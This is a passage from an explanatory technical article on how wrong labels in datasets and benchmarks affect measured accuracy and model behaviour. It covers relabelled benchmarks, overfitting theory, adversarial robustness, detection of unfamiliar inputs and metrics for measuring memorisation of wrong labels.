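Retraining on corrected labels raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.5 points over the original condition. Fixing all the defects also meant removing the duplicates and identification codes, which lowers scores, but the 13 retrained models still scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than they originally had. Overall, the flawed benchmark understated what these designs can achieve on the task, even though it marked the models correct for matching thousands of faulty labels.

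The two findings are compatible because the higher final scores come from models that were trained on better labels and tested without pages that lacked one agreed type. Those scores don't show that the original models were better than their original scores suggested. LayoutLMv3 as first trained scored 94.8% on the original test set and 94.6% on the corrected one. These scores are close only because two effects nearly cancelled out. The model lost credit for the label errors it had repeated, but it no longer lost points on pages without one agreed type.

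The learned errors did more harm on other documents. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 mostly recent pages from other sources. On these pages, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% when trained on the original labels and 97.2% when trained on the corrected ones. Nearly all of that gain came from handwritten pages, so it may not carry over to other collections.

The effects of the repairs are also not additive. For LayoutLMv3, correcting the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 2.7 points, removing the codes lowered it by 0.3 and removing the duplicates lowered it by 1.8. These changes sum to a gain of about half a point, but the actual combined gain was 1.7 points. Most of the difference arises because 13.1% of the pages without duplicates have faulty or unsure labels, against 9.4% of those with duplicates. Removing duplicates from the original test set therefore leaves a higher proportion of bad labels,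 which account for some of the lost accuracy.

Dropping the faulty and unsure pages raised the scores of trained models by 2.3 to 4.1 points and those of zero-shot models by 3.1 to 6.8. It's tempting to read the smaller gain as a measure of how many errors the trained models had learned. But the gain depends on two accuracies. If a share $d$ of the pages is dropped,

$$\text{gain}=d\,(A_{\text{kept}}-A_{\text{dropped}}),$$

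where both accuracies use the recorded labels and $d$ is 11.8%. Solving for $A_{\text{dropped}}$ shows that Jev and CLIP each matched about 21% of the labels on the dropped pages. Jev gained more than twice as much as CLIP simply because it is much better on the other pages.

Models trained on RVL-CDIP matched 58% to 77% of its faulty and unsure labels, while the zero-shot models scored on all test pages matched 17% to 23%. The zero-shot models can't have learned RVL-CDIP's errors, so the gap is good evidence that training on the collection taught models to reproduce them. Trained models could have used labelling patterns, duplicates and codes, and the rates don't show how much each contributed. Some of the agreement is also legitimate, because some of the dropped pages do fit their recorded type.

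### Earlier and later checks of benchmark labels

Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to find the benchmark errors they reported in 2021. It takes class probabilities for each example from a model that has not trained on that example's label. It uses these to estimate how often each true class receives each recorded label, and therefore how many errors to expect. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the recorded label looks least likely compared with the best alternative. On average across the datasets, crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

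The ranking of ImageNet models reversed, with ResNet-18 ahead of NASNet, only on the mislabelled images. Removing the errors left the ranking on the whole test set largely unchanged. To find how common errors would have to be to change the overall ranking, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. Scored against corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. This result assumes that any additional errors would resemble those the search found, and other errors might favour different models.

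Confident learning did badly on RVL-CDIP. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities, while reviewers had found 11.8% faulty or unsure. It flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the reviewers had identified, and the fewest when it used LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the models. The method looks for labels to which the model gives a low probability, but a model that has learned a systematic error gives the wrong label a high one. The 2021 rates could therefore be far too low for datasets with many shared errors.

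Model rankings seem more stable in object detection, where a model has to locate and name every object in an image. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four widely used datasets, which increased the number of labelled objects by 5% to 60%. Models' scores depended heavily on the choice of annotations, but their rankings stayed largely the same. Most annotation errors were missing objects, often small or partly hidden, and few were wrong classes. The study is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks where annotators confuse one class with another.

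### Labels extracted from medical reports

Labels for chest X-rays often come from radiologists' reports. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two of the largest public collections, rule-based programs extracted the labels from the report text. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models trained on incorrect labels can score well on equally flawed reference labels and then fail in practice.

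In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of labels for the same 650 examinations. Radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. Across 12 types of finding, 59% of the findings marked present in the images were negative in the report labels, and 40% of those marked present in the reports were negative in the image labels.

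For two findings, the models that Fytas and colleagues tested scored higher against image labels than against report labels, even though most had trained on labels extracted from reports. The score is how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For lung opacity, the models averaged 0.77 against image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against report labels. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the averages were 0.77 and 0.71.

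One possible reason is that reports draw on a patient's history, which a model can't see in the image. Also, people labelled the test reports, while programs labelled most of the training reports, so the training and test labels need not share extraction errors. Neither the labels from reports nor those from radiologists reading the images are a secure standard. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, agreement between the two radiologists reading the images was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one group of fine-tuned models was ranked on this finding against each set of labels, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.21, so which model looked best depended largely on the choice of labels.

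### One language model labelling both sets

Developers now often use language models to label data, and a model that labels both the training and test sets tends to make the same kinds of errors in each. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on such labels did poorly on rare classes, as did the language model that produced the labels. When sorting e-commerce texts, a classifier trained on labels from a small language model reached 66% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the reference labels. This loss was measurable because the study had reference labels for comparison. A test set labelled by the same small model would probably have hidden much of it.

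In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four language models each label a separate part of a set of 58,000 Bengali social media comments. They instructed the models to answer "No", "Neutral" or "Other" when unsure. On 500 comments that people also labelled, the models missed about 80% of the hateful ones on average. Classifiers trained on the machine labels reached up to 97% accuracy at detecting hate speech when the test labels also came from the language models.

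On the 500 comments with human labels, accuracy was still about 92% for hate speech and sarcasm, but always answering "No" would score 91% for hate speech and 93% for sarcasm. For the topic of a comment, agreement was higher with people than with Claude, one of the four annotating models. One classifier matched 58% of the human labels and 39% of Claude's, but always answering "Other" would also have matched 58% of the human labels. Neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of how much the shared labels inflated the scores.

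Using a different language model for the test labels may not solve the problem, because different models can make similar mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Llama and GPT-4 each assigned labels from a list of 20 to a set of quotations. Llama's average F1 score, which combines the share of the right labels it found with the share of its labels that were right, was 0.44 when measured against labels from unaided people and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The study also found inflated scores when people saw a language model's suggestions while reviewing the reference labels.

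A small human check can sometimes show how much wrong test labels could distort measured accuracy. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its reasoning would lead to a correct answer. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers of one of the two language models studied as correct or incorrect in the training, validation and test data. On test sets for the other model, GPT-4o mini's labels agreed with human ones in 90.9% to 94.8% of cases. If the human labels are right and the agreement is similar for both models, wrong test labels can shift measured accuracy by at most about five to nine points in either direction. The study advises caution with the machine-labelled results, and differences of a few points between classifiers could easily be due to labelling errors.

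## How a model can fit random errors and still score well

If every test label is correct, clean and noisy accuracy are the same, and a model gains nothing by repeating a training error. The score already includes any damage from wrong training labels to ordinary predictions. But it's an average, so it doesn't show where the mistakes fall, and it covers only ordinary inputs from the dataset's classes.

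### Why the damage can stay local

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training example, is one of the simplest models that fits every training label. A wrong label affects only the new examples whose nearest neighbour has that label. If a random 3% of the training labels are wrong and the classes are well separated, about 3% of new examples have a mislabelled nearest neighbour, so the classifier is right about 97% of the time even though it has fitted all of the wrong labels.

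More data doesn't remove this error. With ten times as many training examples, each wrong label affects a region about a tenth as large, but there are ten times as many wrong labels. Taking a majority vote among the nearest neighbours does reduce the error. With two classes and 30% of labels wrong, the majority label among 11 neighbours is wrong only about 8% of the time, and using more neighbours lowers this further. But a classifier that uses voting no longer fits the wrong labels, because the correctly labelled neighbours usually outvote them.

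Some methods can fit random errors in the training labels and still score well. One predicts by a weighted vote of all the training examples, where an example's weight grows without limit as its distance from the new point shrinks to zero. At a training example itself, its own vote outweighs all the others, so the model reproduces its label. A short distance away, the model behaves like an ordinary vote. Each wrong label therefore produces only a narrow spike in the predictions, and the spikes take up less and less space as the training set grows.

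### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to the test error as the training set grows without limit and the noise rate stays fixed. They compare it with the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. For $c$ equally common classes, the definitions are:

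| Type | Test error approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the Bayes error | the spike method above; networks stopped early |
| Tempered | a value between the Bayes error and $1-1/c$ | 1-nearest-neighbour; networks trained to interpolation |
| Catastrophic | $1-1/c$, the error of random guessing | models that are only just large enough to fit the data |

The definitions also cover methods that don't interpolate, which is why networks stopped early appear in the table.

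Mallinar and colleagues derived conditions for each type in kernel regression, which predicts a number by weighting the training labels according to a similarity formula called a kernel. Kernel regression fits some patterns more readily than others, and the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ measure how readily. If $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$ and the model fits the training labels exactly, its squared error on new noisy labels approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The lowest possible error is $\sigma^2$, so overfitting adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, $\alpha=1+1/d$ in $d$ dimensions, so overfitting adds as much error as the noise does in one dimension but only a tenth as much in ten dimensions.

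The overfitting becomes catastrophic when the eigenvalues fall much faster, as they do for the Gaussian kernel. It becomes benign when a penalty stops the model from fitting the labels exactly. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that aren't fully rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions. The result is compatible with earlier proofs of benign overfitting, most of which assume the data have more dimensions than there are training examples.

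Mallinar and colleagues also trained image networks to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted every training label, including the flipped ones, made more errors on clean test labels as the share of flipped labels rose, and larger training sets did not remove these errors. In their classification experiments generally, the test error approached the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of labels led to about 10% test error. When they stopped training at the best moment on a two-digit recognition task, the error approached zero even with many flipped labels. It is not known whether networks that fit every training label overfit benignly on some other task.

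*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) confirmed on CIFAR-10 that clean accuracy falls as a network fits more wrong labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used ImageNet with 10% wrong labels and penalised memorisation. Test accuracy was highest when the penalty kept the network from fitting many wrong labels but left its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images high. Models can also fit wrong labels and still generalise on tasks without images. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, which can fit every answer and later generalise.

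### Double descent

The damage from fitted noise also depends on the size of the model. In the traditional view, test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit all the training labels. Label noise makes this peak higher, but the error falls again as the model grows further.

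Linear regression shows why. Take $n$ training examples with $p$ independent, normally distributed features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. If several solutions fit the data exactly, choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The expected squared error that the noise adds on new examples is

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p>n+1.$$

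With 100 examples, the noise adds $1.0\sigma^2$ for 50 features, $10\sigma^2$ for 90, $11\sigma^2$ for 110 and $0.11\sigma^2$ for 1,000. At the threshold, only one set of coefficients fits every label, and it often needs very large values to do so. With many more features, the solution can spread each labelling error thinly over all of them. (Its total error may still be high, because choosing small coefficients also shrinks the real signal.)

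The models with 110 and 1,000 features both fit every noisy label, but the noise adds about 100 times as much error to the 110-feature model as to the 1,000-feature one. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the noise has done.

Test error can follow a similar curve during training, falling at first, rising as the model fits the noise, and then falling again. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theoretical model in which the second fall occurs for smaller models with moderate label noise.

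### When 30% of cats are labelled as objects

The average can look good even when the errors are concentrated in one class. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects and relabelled a random 30% of the training cats as objects. Cats are a tenth of the images, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its classification of other animals was largely unchanged, even though the labels did not distinguish cats from other animals.

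If the network made no other mistakes, its accuracy would be 97% on average and 70% on cats. These errors were avoidable, because "animal" was still the best guess for every cat. The network behaved as if it drew a label for each cat at random, in the proportions found in the training data.

If the test labels for cats contain the same kind of random errors, they hide part of the damage. Consider only the cats. A model that draws labels in this way matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

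$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58.$$

On one kind of image, a model that fits the random label errors has 70% clean accuracy and 58% noisy accuracy. A model that always predicts the true label has 100% clean accuracy and 70% noisy accuracy. The difference is 30 points on clean labels and 12 on noisy ones. If there are no other errors, averaging over all ten kinds of image reduces the difference to 3 points on clean labels and only 1.2 on noisy ones.

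*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with two classes and independent label noise at rate $\varepsilon$, some deep networks that fit their training labels have an error close to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ on noisy test labels. For $\varepsilon=0.3$, that is 42%. The proof covers networks whose weights are all 0 or 1, chosen either as the smallest network that fits the data or at random from those that do. Ordinary training does not choose networks in either way, so the result supports the same pattern in ordinarily trained networks without fully explaining it.

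Nakkiran and Bansal proposed a more general rule, which they call feature calibration. Let $L(x)$ be any grouping of the inputs, such as "cat" or "truck", that the same kind of model could learn to recognise with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ from the same number of examples. They conjecture that, for interpolating models,

$$(L(x),h(x))\approx_{\varepsilon}(L(x),\tilde y),$$

meaning that within such groups the model gives each label to new examples about as often as the training data do. The probabilities of any outcome on the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$. They proved this for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers under a mild condition, and found it in networks, kernel methods and decision trees.

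The rule also holds without added noise. AlexNet, an older image network, identified only 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly and was often wrong about which dogs were terriers. Yet it labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%.

The cat result fails for a simple fully connected network, which can't tell cats from dogs reliably enough. It also fails if training stops before the network fits the wrong labels. Ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, don't follow the rule either. If 11 networks each classified a cat correctly with 70% probability and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 92% of the time. Networks trained on the same wrong labels would probably gain less from voting. The conjecture doesn't specify exactly which models and datasets it covers, so a developer can't assume it holds for a new model or dataset.

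### Errors concentrated in one subgroup

In medicine, errors may be concentrated in images from one hospital or machine. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this with about 192,000 mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained a network to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue. In one experiment, they changed labels only for images from Fujifilm machines, which supplied 2.7% of the data. Within that group, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as less dense. This made about 0.35% of the training labels wrong.

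With correct test labels, the share of dense Fujifilm images that the network detected fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. For Hologic machines, which supplied 89% of the images, the share fell from 91.5% to 91.4%. If the test set had the same mixture of machines as the whole dataset, overall accuracy fell only from about 90.5% to 90.1%.

Most Fujifilm images in the relabelled category still had the right label, so the best guess hadn't changed. But the network's scores for dense Fujifilm images had shifted towards the other class, and one threshold applied to all machines. Stanley and colleagues suggest that this combination caused the loss. They didn't train the network until it fitted every training label, so random errors within a recognisable group can do harm even if the model doesn't memorise each one.

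With the same error rate in the labels of a random third of all images, which the network couldn't distinguish from the rest, detection in that third fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. These figures come from thresholds set with correct validation labels. When the validation labels contained the same errors, detection in the random third fell to 82.6%. When the errors were in the Hologic labels instead, detection for Hologic was 51.8% with wrong validation labels, compared with 89.8% with correct ones. Wrong validation labels make some correct detections look like false alarms, which pushes the threshold too high.

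*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes label noise concentrated in minority subgroups as an overlooked problem and introduces a test with up to 60% wrong labels in those groups. With two classes, a rate above 50% makes the wrong label more likely than the right one, so a model would be wrong about those groups even if it memorised nothing.

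### Weaker resistance to adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Fitting a wrong label can make a model more vulnerable to these examples, even if the label hardly affects its predictions on ordinary inputs. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for data that form dense clusters, each belonging to a single class.

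Suppose there are 100 equally common clusters and 50,000 training examples, of which a random 1% have wrong labels. The chance that a cluster of 500 examples contains no wrong label is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, so nearly every new example shares a cluster with a mislabelled training example. If the model fits all the labels, an attacker who can move an input across its cluster can almost always change the prediction. The model could still be right on nearly every unaltered input if each wrong label affected only a tiny region.

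Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on 4,000 images made by adding random variation to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some labels and trained a network until it made no training errors. In the setting with the most variation, test error stayed near zero over a range of label-noise rates, while error under adversarial attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the opposite digit. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack rose much faster than ordinary test error.

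Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, reduces the memorisation of wrong labels but doesn't prevent it. Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training labels, or 9,000. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were randomised. It therefore still fitted most of the randomised labels.

The theory doesn't explain the size of the effect. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters and proved that enough random noise makes any interpolating model vulnerable. But they roughly estimated that the theorem would need about $10^{784}$ examples to account for the effect seen on MNIST with 50,000. They also showed that this number can't be much lower for arbitrary models and data, and suggested that the way networks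 generalise makes them more vulnerable.

Real labelling mistakes may harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal compared CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong, with random errors at the same rate. Networks that fitted the human errors were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random errors did more damage. The images that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, far from most others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern under adversarial training, where wrong labels on hard images had little effect on accuracy under attack, but wrong labels on normal images lowered it. Both kinds of error lowered ordinary accuracy, so one could not tell from a high score which kind was worse for robustness.

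### Worse detection of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for clothing photographs has no correct label for a picture of a horse. Developers often add a detector that uses the classifier's outputs or internal features to flag such unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 image classifiers trained with correct or partly wrong labels. They measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less familiar than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%.

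With 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the median detection score fell by more than 5%. The best result for a common detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, fell from 91.3% with correct labels to 85.2% with human errors and 82.4% with symmetric noise. Wrong labels also lowered classification accuracy, so an ordinary test would have revealed part of the problem. But different kinds of noise at the same rate gave similar accuracy and different detection scores, and symmetric noise usually gave the lowest detection scores.

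Many detectors also had trouble distinguishing images the classifier had misclassified from unfamiliar images. The detector based on the classifier's highest predicted probability had a median score of about 50% on this task, however accurate the classifier was. Detectors that measure an image's distance from the training data in the network's internal features performed best. Stopping training early helped almost all methods.

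Methods designed for noisy labels can restore accuracy without restoring a model's ability to detect unfamiliar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 50% symmetric noise, six of them reached between 74.6% and 79.3% accuracy, but their scores for detecting similar but unfamiliar images ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%.

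Differences between methods don't prove that label noise was the cause. More direct evidence comes from training one of them, DivideMix, on clean labels and then separately on noisy ones. Noise could lower its score for telling its own mistakes apart from unfamiliar images, from about 71% to 50%, even while it made fewer mistakes. These results are from single runs, and those on naturally occurring errors were mixed. On a set of food photographs, the most accurate method was also the best at detecting unfamiliar images. *A noisy elephant in the room* prompted work on fixes, and *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports better detection from a method that corrects for label noise during training.

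### When fitted noise is harmless

Suppose an app that sorts holiday photographs scores 97% on correctly labelled test pictures from the same source as its users' pictures. If mistakes are equally serious for every kind of picture, nobody is trying to fool the app, and it doesn't need to reject unfamiliar images, then 97% is the right figure for its purpose, however many wrong training labels the network fitted.

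Fitting the errors may still have lowered accuracy somewhat, and better labels or earlier stopping could recover the loss. If test error rises one for one with random label noise, as in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, a noise rate of 0.15% adds about 0.15 percentage points of test error and a rate of 10% adds about ten. At the lower rate, correcting the labels may not be worth the effort.

The same 97% would be misleading if the app had to work equally well for cats, and a separate score for cats would reveal the problem. It would also be misleading if the developers used the network to label their own training pictures, because a model that has fitted every training label reproduces every wrong label, however well it does on new pictures.

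## Measuring accuracy separately on rightly and wrongly labelled training examples

The most direct way to find out whether a model has fitted wrong labels is to train it on data in which the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct, such as MNIST, and keep a copy of them as the true labels.
2. Replace a chosen share of the training labels in each class with wrong ones, and keep a list of the altered examples.
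3. Train the model on the altered labels with the usual settings.
4. At regular checkpoints, run the model on the whole training set and on a test set with true labels.

Each checkpoint gives four figures: accuracy on the rightly labelled training examples, the memorised fraction $M$, the retained fraction $R$ and clean test accuracy. $M$ is the share of wrongly labelled training examples for which the model predicts the wrong recorded label, and $R$ is the share for which it predicts the true label. $M$ and $R$ needn't add up to 100%, because the model can also predict a third label.

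In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tracked its predictions separately for the rightly and wrongly labelled images. The network first predicted the true labels, even for many of the wrongly labelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels.

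$M$ is more precise when more labels are altered. With 3,000 altered labels (5% of MNIST's training set), its standard error is at most 0.9 percentage points. With 50, it can be as high as seven points.

### What overall training accuracy leaves out

Training software usually reports one accuracy for the whole training set. If $\eta$ is the training set's noise rate and $A_{\text{right}}$ is accuracy on the rightly labelled examples, then

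$$\text{training accuracy}=(1-\eta)\,A_{\text{right}}+\eta M.$$

Very different models can therefore have the same training accuracy. In these invented examples, 20% of the training labels are wrong:

| Model | Accuracy on rightly labelled examples | $M$ | $R$ | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the classes and fitted no errors | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Has fitted some of the errors | 90% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
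| Has memorised four in five labels, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The first model would probably do well on new data and the third badly. $R$ doesn't appear in the formula, so you can't use training accuracy to distinguish a model that corrects the errors from one that gives a different wrong answer.

Training accuracy above $1-\eta$ puts a lower bound on $M$, because a model can only exceed that level by fitting wrong labels. At 90% training accuracy with 20% noise, $M$ must be at least $(0.9-0.8)/0.2=50\%$. But this calculation requires the noise rate, which developers rarely know. They can't infer it from the final training accuracy if the network has fitted every label, as in the random-label experiments.

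### Matching a wrong label by chance

$M$ can be above zero even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose a model classifies 20% of all foxes as dogs, whatever their recorded labels. It will then predict "dog" for about 20% of the foxes that annotators mislabelled "dog", so $M$ for those foxes will be about 20%.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, define a chance level for $M$. Let $m_y(k)$ be the share of all training examples of true class $y$ for which the model predicts class $k$. The chance level is the average of $m_y(\tilde y)$ over the wrongly labelled examples, and the corrected measure is

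$$\kappa=\frac{M-M_{\text{chance}}}{1-M_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is zero when the model matches wrong labels only as often as chance predicts, and one when it matches all of them. For MNIST with 40% pair-flip noise, $M$ was 21.0% after one epoch and the chance level was 19.4%, so $\kappa$ was only about 2%. Without the correction, the network would appear to have already memorised a fifth of the wrong labels. With symmetric noise at rates up to 80%, the chance level after one epoch was never above 2.1%, so the correction hardly mattered.

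$\kappa$ is not a share of examples, because the chance level is calculated with the memorised examples included and rises as the model memorises more of them. If a model has memorised half of the wrong labels under 40% pair-flip noise and makes no other mistakes, it gives the wrong label for 20% of each class. The chance level is then 0.2, so $\kappa$ is $(0.5-0.2)/0.8=0.375$, although $M$ is 0.5.

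*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks can start to fit wrong labels before right ones, but its MNIST results are no evidence of this, because the network matched wrong labels about as often as it would by chance. With 5% label noise, it matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one epoch. A network that predicts the true digit 2.9% of the time, and spreads its other answers evenly over the other nine digits, would match $(1-0.029)/9=10.8\%$ of the wrong labels by chance. After the second epoch, the network matched 46.3% of the right labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, compared with a chance level of 6.0% for the wrong labels.

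The paper's main experiments are harder to dismiss. They use sums modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, so chance accuracy is only about 1%. The networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the right ones. Each training update used the whole training set, which the paper suggests gives a small group of wrong labels a larger push per example. It also suggests that this effect weakens or disappears with the small batches normally used in training.

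### Memorisation of wrong digit labels

Baygorrea and Gomes applied the procedure to all 60,000 MNIST training images. They used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 parameters, and trained it for 200 epochs. Sixty of the main study's 89 runs used symmetric label noise, with ten runs at each of six rates from 0% to 100%. The table gives averages for the four intermediate rates.

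| Noise rate | $R$ at epoch 5 | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when $M$ reaches 10% | Epoch when $M$ reaches 50% | Final $M$ | Final clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
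| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks predicted the true digit for 83% to 96% of the wrongly labelled images, and $M$ was at most 3%. Training accuracy was very misleading because, with 80% noise, it was only 20.0% even though the network recognised more than four in five of the wrongly labelled digits.

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, but $M$ reached 10% only around epochs 10 to 12. Clean test accuracy fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. By the end of training, it was within six percentage points of the proportion of training labels that were correct, similar to what Mallinar and colleagues found. A network trained on correct labels scored 98.5% at the end.

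With 100% symmetric noise, when every training label was wrong, final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are always wrong still carry information, because each one rules out a digit, and the network learned enough from them to avoid the true digit almost every time. When the researchers instead drew each label at random from all ten digits, so that about a tenth were right, test accuracy was 10.1%. To get labels that carry no information, an experimenter should therefore draw them from all the classes, including the true one, and count only the wrong ones as label errors.

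Baygorrea and Gomes added 280 exploratory runs with Fashion-MNIST, pair-flip noise and different training settings. The results under symmetric noise were similar, but all the runs used the same small network design. Larger networks or ones designed for images might memorise at a different pace.

### Memorisation information

A model's predictions may depend on wrong training labels without reproducing them. Suppose it classifies foxes labelled "dog" as cats, those labelled "cat" as rabbits and those labelled "rabbit" as dogs. $M$ is zero because the model never predicts the recorded label, but anyone who knows the animal is a fox can work out that label from the prediction.

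Baygorrea and Gomes measure this dependence with what they call memorisation information. It compares how uncertain the recorded label $\tilde y$ is when one knows only the true class $y$, and when one also knows the model's prediction $\hat y$:

$$\mathcal{M}_I=\frac{H(\tilde y\mid y)-H(\tilde y\mid y,\hat y)}{H(\tilde y\mid y)}.$$

Here $H$ is conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains about one quantity when another is known. $\mathcal{M}_I$ is zero if the prediction adds nothing to what the true class reveals about the recorded label, and one if the prediction reveals the recorded label completely. In the fox example, $\mathcal{M}_I$ is one, although $M$ is zero.

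An $\mathcal{M}_I$ of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has memorised half of the wrong labels. With 80% noise on MNIST, $M$ reached 50% at epoch 23, but $\mathcal{M}_I$ didn't reach 0.5 until epoch 34 when calculated from the network's top answer, or epoch 48 when calculated from its full set of predicted probabilities.

As a control, after training, the researchers gave test images wrong labels, drawing them in the same way as the wrong labels in the training set. The network had never seen these labels, so its predictions could not depend on them. At epoch 200, $\mathcal{M}_I$ under symmetric noise was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set and between 0.014 and 0.031 on the test set.

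The test value was not exactly zero because coincidences in a finite sample look like dependence. Baygorrea and Gomes estimated this bias by shuffling the recorded labels within each true class. After they subtracted it, the test value stayed within 0.0034 of zero in every run. The control mainly checks the calculation, because labels drawn after training can't have influenced the model.

In practice, the measure added little to the simpler figures. For symmetric noise with $c$ classes, the share $e$ of training examples on which the prediction differs from the recorded label sets a lower limit:

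$$\mathcal{M}_I\ge 1-\frac{-e\ln e-(1-e)\ln(1-e)+e\ln(c-1)}{H(\tilde y\mid y)}.$$

The limit applies while $e$ is no larger than $(c-1)/c$. With 20% noise, the final training accuracy of 99.2% implies a value of at least 0.93, and the measured value was 0.95. Across the runs, the measured value was usually only a few hundredths above the limit. Its correlation with $M$ during training was 0.99 in the typical run, but this is a weak test because both rise as training continues.

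The main advantage of $\mathcal{M}_I$ is that it needs no chance correction. With 40% pair-flip noise, uncorrected $M$ passed 10% before the second epoch on average, while $\kappa$ passed it at about epoch 7 and $\mathcal{M}_I$ at epoch 11. Part of the difference between $\kappa$ and $\mathcal{M}_I$ comes from their scales. For most purposes, $M$ and $R$ with a chance correction should be enough.

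### A failed substitute for the true labels

$M$, $R$, $\kappa$ and $\mathcal{M}_I$ all require the true labels, so Baygorrea and Gomes also tested statistical complexity, which doesn't. It multiplies the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities by their distance from an even spread. It is zero when the probabilities are all equal or when one of them is 100%, and highest in between. If its average peaked at a predictable point relative to memorisation, developers could use the peak to decide when to stop training.

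The researchers wrote down ten hypotheses and pass criteria before the main runs. Five passed, four failed and they couldn't test one. One of the passes merely confirmed that the software calculated the formulas correctly. The failures all concerned attempts to use complexity and related measures:

- Two measures were supposed to peak while the network was memorising. One always did, but the period was so long that this says little. The other did so in only 55% of runs.
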